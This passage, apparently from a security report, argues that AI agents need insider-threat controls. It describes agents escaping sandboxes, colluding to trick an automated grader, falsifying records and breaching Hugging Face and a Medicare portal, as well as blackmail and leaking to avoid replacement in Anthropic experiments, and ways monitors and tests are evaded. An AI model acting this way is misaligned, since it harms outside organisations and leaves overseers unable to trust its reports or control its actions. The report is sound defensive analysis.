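Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick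 it into passing them. OpenAI's report places more emphasis on the agents' search for the answers.

The agents turned to cheating mostly when they were stuck. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI's training had made the problem worse by rewarding earlier agents that succeeded by probing for access they were not meant to have. Such probing became more common during one training run.

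The independent investigators took no payment, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, which could redact what they wrote, and they did not check OpenAI's report. The two accounts also seem to differ on whether agents falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if an agent's transcript and those logs are separate records, and anyone who relies on the logs to investigate an agent would want to know whether they are.

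By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. It removed the software store from the research environment, restricted outgoing connections and required stronger sandboxes. It also extended monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

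### An Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public learned of it two months afterwards. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending, and had let it use the internet. Like any visitor, the agent could read the published figures on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the block. It read non-public files, including parts of the portal's programs and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

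The agent was an insider only in relation to OpenAI, not the Australian government. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach from emails and text messages that the government released in November. The breach occurred on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks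 Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay but said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

The government set up a taskforce, and the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a change specific to this case. In September, Marles said that the agent's contact with the websites of three other public bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". But Information Age later reported that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

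### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations it had misconfigured. The earliest of these dated from April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

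In a test of this kind, evaluators want the model to attack a practice target, so attacking is within its permissions. The harm occurs because the test staff are running differs from the one they think they have built. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with the setting that left about 50,000 contractors without filters. Whether a model recognised that its targets were real matters when judging the model, but the organisations were broken into either way.

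Anthropic said in a late-August post on its alignment and security efforts that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, Google and Meta have also revealed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other systems.

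### Whose insider was the agent?

| Incident | Access the agent was given | Source of the harm | Insider to | Outsider to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | A live database | Permissions it held | The customer | Nobody harmed |
| GitHub post, 2026 | A sandbox and Slack | Access it gained | OpenAI | The public contest |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | A sandbox and a shared software store | Access it gained, after misuse of a credential it held | OpenAI | Hugging Face and users of two other services |
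| Medicare portal, 2026 | The internet | Access it gained | OpenAI | The Australian government |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | A test environment | Wrong configuration | Anthropic | Three organisations |

Replit's agent harmed the person who had given it access. In most of the other cases, the agent was an insider at its developer but harmed someone outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not even passengers. An ordinary threat model can easily omit this kind of harm. The developer lists what it wants to protect, such as weights, code and customer data, and an attack on another company may affect none of these. The victim plans for attacks by outsiders but has no control over how the developer supervises its agents.

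The agents are also hard to classify as malicious, coerced or careless insiders. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But "careless" doesn't fit either, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway. An employee who broke into another company to find out how to pass an appraisal would likewise have acted deliberately, even if they didn't want to do any damage.

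### Standing permissions and containment

The deletion of Lemkin's database is the clearest example of the harm a standing permission can allow. Without write access to the live data, the agent could not have deleted it, whether or not it followed its instructions. Permissions do less to limit harm when agents can gain access that nobody gave them. Preventing harm then depends more on containment, the barriers meant to keep an agent inside its sandbox.

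OpenAI's response to the outage of 4 July is a rough test of how much withdrawing a permission helps. Staff withdrew the shared password and blocked the known weaknesses in the store, but left it connected to both the sandboxes and the outside world. That connection was also a standing permission, though nobody had listed it as one. The tests resumed on 7 July, and an agent reached the internet just after midnight, Greenwich time, on 8 July, so the repair held for about a day at most. Staff eventually removed the store, which both reduced permissions and improved containment.

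Standing permissions at Hugging Face also affected how much the agents could reach. Once inside, the agents collected credentials that gave them access to the company's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. Narrower permissions on each machine would have limited that access, though they would not have kept the agents out.

Time limits on permissions probably help less with agents than with people, because an agent can do in an afternoon what might take a human intruder weeks. The agents went from a single foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, and the Medicare breach apparently took about an hour.

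Containment has to withstand a very large number of attempts. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Suppose that there were 20,000 and that each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%.

For the 1,000 privileged staff in the earlier illustration, the same odds gave a 9.5% chance a year. The agents were not independent either, because they were copies of a few models and one that found a weakness could post it for the rest. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, whereas human conspirators first have to find and trust each other.

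According to The New York Times, OpenAI disclosed in September that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of older activity found more cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What the assessments had named

OpenAI's research sandboxes were meant to prevent "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity", so its threat model already included an agent reaching the internet. The company had not planned for separate agents to cooperate, or for them to get out through a software store. It says the controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. It also admits that its existing evaluations had missed the behaviour that led it to pause access to the long-running model.

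That defence is weaker for July than for May, because by July the company had seen several warnings. If Transformer's dating is right, the long-running model had escaped its sandbox by about 11 May. Around 26 May an internal team saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test whose agents were passing messages through the store. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the store, yet the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from OpenAI's report that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

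The report adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. The warning signs about Jack Teixeira had failed to get through in much the same way.

The attack on Hugging Face would apparently not count as a reportable incident in California, or under the laws that New York and Illinois had passed, according to Mackenzie Arnold, a specialist in AI law quoted by Transformer.

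Two OpenAI employees had also emailed warnings to top executives months before the attack. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) in The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security followed and that staff had raised similar concerns for months.

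OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some development and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, and its sources are anonymous. The employees' warning was about poor monitoring, not specifically about agents attacking another company.

On monitoring, though, OpenAI's own report largely supports the two employees. Before the attack, the company had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research tests. It now says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI is making this claim in hindsight, about a system that staff improved after studying the attack, but the claim concerns the same weakness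 that the employees had described.

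## Treating AI agents as insiders

The agents at Replit, OpenAI and Anthropic had all been given access, but most insider programmes would not have covered them because those programmes' rules apply only to people. Martin and Mercer, as well as Pistillo and colleagues, want security teams to cover agents too. They argue that an agent, like an employee, has authorised access and can use it in ways that harm the organisation.

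### Two proposals

Paul Martin used to run the UK's personnel security authority, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. In early 2025, they defined an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and said the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They complained that few personnel security specialists were thinking about AI and few AI experts about insiders. They wanted the two professions to work together, perhaps under the new name "insider security".

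In a June 2026 memo to the US government, Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test each AI model in the conditions of its intended job, monitor it continuously, and add controls that still work if the model gets past the tests and monitoring. They also want agencies to decide in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and how to withdraw its permissions and review the case. The memo is from the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and so has a professional interest in more testing.

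### How well the argument holds up

The claim about access is well supported, at least for the US military. Its classified networks now run AI models. More than 1.3 million people have used its platform GenAI.mil, and the agents they create there may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data. The National Security Agency reportedly uses models to search computer systems for exploitable weaknesses, and the IAEA counts knowledge of such weaknesses as one of an insider's advantages.

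The number of users does not show how much access the models have. A chatbot that sees only the text its user pastes in has less access than a cleaner with a badge. But organisations often adopt AI because it can process far more material than a person, so they tend to give it large-scale access, as Martin and Mercer point out.

Pistillo and colleagues are less convincing when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The US government's definition of insider threat includes unwitting harm, so an agent that deletes the wrong records qualifies regardless of intent. Deliberate harm is harder to establish. The memo lists behaviour that researchers have seen in tests, including leaking information, sabotage, lying to overseers and secretly using restricted tools, but Pistillo and colleagues accept that a model may not behave this way in ordinary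 use.

Martin and Mercer are more cautious about attributing motives to AI. They describe an experiment in which a model traded shares on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. In their view, the model had simply failed to infer what any employee would find obvious, that it is best to do what the management says. Clearer instructions may correct such a misunderstanding but are less likely to correct a persistent tendency to deceive.

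The claim that insider definitions refer to people is mostly right. According to Pistillo and colleagues, "most, but not all" of the US frameworks refer to a person. Section 951 of the 2017 defence authorisation act and the Defense Department's instruction on insider threats both do, while the manual for contractors with classified information refers to "personnel". The EU code of practice is an exception because its insider measures also cover models. Ordinary computer security rules apply to agents too, which narrows the gap. But an insider programme written for people may leave nobody responsible for checking an agent before it gets access, repeating the check, or telling the insider threat team when the agent behaves oddly.

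### The blackmail experiments of 2025

*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025, is the best-known evidence that a model might act against the organisation using it. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. In one scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Nobody told it to threaten him. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

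In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Some did so because the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goal, even when nobody threatened to replace them. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model leaked anything.

Martin and Mercer had written a few months earlier that an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile solely because its owner was about to retire it. The experiments count against that prediction, but not strongly, because the set-up was highly artificial. The researchers had put the affair and the replacement plan in front of the model and left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. An employer therefore cannot use the rates to estimate how often an AI office assistant would blackmail anyone. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

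The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

Developers have since replaced these models. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never misbehaved in similar tests, but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this recognition, some of the misbehaviour returned. Little misbehaviour in a well-known scenario is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that agents can do serious harm without being told to, because it involved a real company. However, the agents were trying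 to pass a test and showed no sign of resenting their employer.

### How an agent comes to hold standing permissions

An agent needs an account on each system it uses. It often gets a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Service accounts work well for a program that copies the same files every night, because an administrator can list exactly what access the program needs. An agent's needs vary from task to task, so the administrator may grant it broad access to avoid interruptions.

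The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit an AI agent's access. The directorate wrote it with agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent handle purchases, gives it access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it can change contracts and approve payments, while the logs record only the activity of a trusted agent.

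An employee can also let an agent use their login. The agent can then do everything the employee can, even if its task needs only a small part of that access. If the agent does harm, investigators reading the logs may blame the employee. A dishonest employee could also do harm and claim the agent did it.

Permissions also accumulate because nobody withdraws them. People tend to keep their old access when they change jobs, and Martin and Mercer expect the same of AI systems. An agent might even persuade a systems manager that it needs more access to do its work. Passwords and digital keys that never expire make the problem worse, particularly when several agents share them, as many of OpenAI's test runs did before the Hugging Face attack. Some software checks permissions only when an agent starts, so the agent can keep using access that an administrator has since removed.

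A malicious employee can also exploit an agent with too much access. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write to almost any file. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it, and the employee gets records deleted that they could not have deleted themselves. Security specialists call a program misused in this way a "confused deputy". An assessor who lists privileged insiders therefore has to include everyone who can give instructions to a privileged agent.

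### Identity, expiry and scope

The agencies recommend that each agent have its own identity, with a digital key that no other agent shares. The organisation keeps a register of approved agents, regularly compares it with the agents that are running, and refuses access to any not on the register. Investigators can then tell an agent's actions from an employee's, and administrators can shut off one agent without locking out a whole department.

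A separate identity does not by itself limit what an agent can do, so the agencies want agents to get new credentials for each sensitive action and lose their credentials when a job is finished. They also want permissions to cover only the systems, operations and time that the task requires. An agent correcting one customer's address, for example, might get permission to edit that record for five minutes, but not to export the customer database.

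Time limits on an agent's permissions do little if a program approves every request automatically, since the agent can ask again. They also make recurring jobs less convenient. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from incoming email. Its user would probably tire of renewing the permission each morning and make it permanent.

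It is harder to decide in advance what access an agent will need. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. They also ask how an agent should prove that it is acting on a person's behalf, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. For example, an employee may be allowed to read each of ten documents but not the conclusion that follows from all of them.

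NIST has not answered these questions yet. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of them, and NIST invites more comments there. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". NIST has yet to draft a project description. For now, organisations can follow the six agencies' general advice, but there is no finished American standard for agent identity.

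### Human approval and logs

A person can approve an agent's actions before it carries them out, but approving all of them is rarely practical. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each review takes 30 seconds, reviewing them all takes more than eight hours, while reviewing only the 20 most dangerous takes ten minutes. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who receive too many approval requests may click through them without reading, which creates an illusion of oversight.

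The agencies advise organisations to reserve approval for actions that would do serious damage or be hard to undo, such as deleting important records, and to have the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need it. Even an everyday task can include such an action. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking classes for its user, and could not reverse the change.

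Logs should record each instruction, each use of a tool and each change of permissions. The agencies recommend running agents where they cannot edit the logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. They also acknowledge that agents produce long, repetitive records in which a warning sign is easy to miss. An agent can fill a log much faster than an engineer can, so software has to check most of the entries. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also suggested alerts for unusual behaviour and a means of halting the agent, without which staff may learn of a loss but be unable to prevent it.

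### Vetting an agent

Martin and Mercer compare security measures for people with possible equivalents for AI. The table builds on their comparison and adds the main weakness of each equivalent.

| Measure for people | Equivalent for an agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | A unique digital key and an entry in a register | A thief can copy the key |
| CV and references | The developer's description of the model, test scores and its reputation with other users | The developer wants to sell the model |
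| Criminal record check | None yet, though a public body could record misconduct by AI systems | One model may run in thousands of places that report nothing |
| Psychological assessment | Repeated tests in the conditions of the job | The model may recognise a test |
| Re-vetting | Re-testing after a change of model, prompt or tools | The developer may change the model without telling users |
| Two-person rule | Approval by a person or a different model | People get tired, and models may share the same fault |
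| Monitoring | A record of every action, with automatic alerts | There is too much for people to read |
| Dismissal or prosecution | Withdrawing permissions, or restoring an earlier version | It may not deter other agents |

Re-vetting people at fixed intervals makes sense because their lives change gradually and often out of the employer's sight. An agent can change completely in an afternoon if its developer replaces the underlying model or its owner rewrites its instructions. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may test an upgrade less carefully than the original, and that a supplier can alter part of a commercial AI system without the customer knowing. A customer who wants to re-test after every change therefore needs a contract that requires the supplier to announce changes, or the right to stay on a fixed version. An agent can also change through its own work, by storing false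 information in its memory and relying on it in later tasks, so occasional re-testing at fixed intervals is still useful.

Giving an AI agent new tools can affect its risk as much as changing its model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of abilities: reading private data, receiving material from untrusted sources, and communicating with the outside world. Suppose an agent checks suppliers' invoices against a company's private accounts. The invoices are untrusted because an attacker could hide an instruction in one, but the agent has no way to send the accounts to anyone. If the company later lets it email suppliers, a hidden instruction could make it send them the accounts. The old test results would no longer show that the agent is safe, even though its model hasn't changed. The company should test it again or, better, allow it to email only approved addresses.

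This is closer to continuous vetting than to a check every five years, but continuous vetting checks records of arrests and debts. For agents, the useful alert would be that their model, instructions, tools or permissions have changed. An organisation can generate most of these alerts itself, without searching anyone's private records.

### Where agents differ from people

Agents are much easier to test than employees. Martin and Mercer suggest that a model's owner could evaluate it in a day, given enough resources. A tester can also put the same model through the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail each time. If it misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent runs, the tester can be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.1% of the time in those conditions. But an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day and misbehaves in just under 0.1% of them could still misbehave almost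 ten times a day.

The result also depends on the model not recognising the tests. The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of the 3,000 runs reveal anything about its normal behaviour, and they can rule out only a rate of misbehaviour above about 1%. If it recognises every test, the runs reveal nothing about its normal behaviour. Job applicants also behave better at interviews, but colleagues then see them at work for years. Monitoring an agent in real use similarly shows how it normally behaves, provided the agent cannot tell which of its actions anyone will examine.

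A false alarm about an agent also does less harm than one about a person. An innocent employee who fails a test may lose a career, which is one reason biologists resisted reliability programmes, whereas an owner who suspends an innocent agent loses some working time. Monitoring an agent's every action also raises fewer privacy concerns, although the logs may contain private information about its users.

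Copies of an AI agent are less reliable checks on one another than human colleagues are. If two employees each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being hostile, the chance that both are hostile is 1 in 100 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model has a hidden tendency to cause harm, the chance that two copies of it both have the tendency is still 1 in 10,000. Requiring the copies to approve each other's work therefore adds no protection against it.

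The same difference affects large groups. Among the 1,000 employees in the earlier illustration, the chance of at least one hostile person is about 9.5%, and there would rarely be more than one. Among 1,000 copies of the model, the chance is only 0.01%, but all 1,000 would have the hostile tendency. Both groups average 0.1 hostile members, but a security team that can handle one hostile employee may be unable to stop 1,000 hostile agents.

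The calculation somewhat exaggerates the danger, because copies with the same tendency can still act differently, whether by chance or because their instructions and information differ. One copy may catch another's random mistake. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different companies check one another, which should help more, but these checks would not be fully independent because the models learn from much of the same material. In Anthropic's experiments, models from five companies blackmailed the executive in most runs.

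Punishment is also a weak deterrent for AI agents. Many employees behave partly because they fear dismissal or prison. Martin and Mercer list decommissioning as a sanction for an AI system, but that protects the organisation by removing the agent, and there is little reason to expect other agents to behave better as a result. The blackmail experiments suggest that threatening to replace a model might even provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Developers can use training to discourage misconduct, though OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for probing for access they were not supposed to have. Deterrence works better on the people around the agent. An employee who misuses it can still go to prison, and a named owner who is accountable for its actions has a reason to limit its permissions.

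### The case for treating agents as software

The six agencies prefer to manage agents through ordinary computer security. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", because these systems run on software and hardware and face many of the same attacks. On this view, a company should contain an agent as it would any other program that might fail, and give it only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The company can do this without deciding whether the agent is loyal.

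There are good reasons for this approach. Talk of trustworthy agents may encourage managers to give a model more access because it passed a test, just as background checks have given employers too much confidence in people. Personnel security also rests on little evidence, as Martin and Mercer admit, so it is an odd model for a new field to copy. Many technical barriers work regardless of why an agent behaves as it does. The Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the agent's reasoning that no instruction can override.

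Containment alone is not enough, however, because an agent must have access to something to be useful. An agent that pays invoices needs access to the payment system, and a barrier around that system cannot stop a mistaken payment that is within the agent's limits. Barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's did. The agencies recommend several measures similar to those used for staff, including separation of duties, human approval, and reduced trust in an agent that has behaved oddly. They also warn that an attacker could use a compromised agent as an insider threat.

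Treating an AI agent as software and treating it as an insider therefore lead to many of the same precautions. The software view is better for deciding what access to grant, because it does not depend on judging the agent's intentions. The insider view is more useful for listing possible attackers, because it leads assessors to consider what an agent could do with the permissions it already has. It also gives them a reason to reconsider this whenever the agent changes.

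If organisations followed the agencies' advice to keep AI agents away from sensitive work, much of this would be unnecessary. But the US military lets agents work with sensitive data, even though the National Security Agency helped write that advice. Organisations that accept this risk need both strict containment and the testing and monitoring that Pistillo and colleagues recommend.
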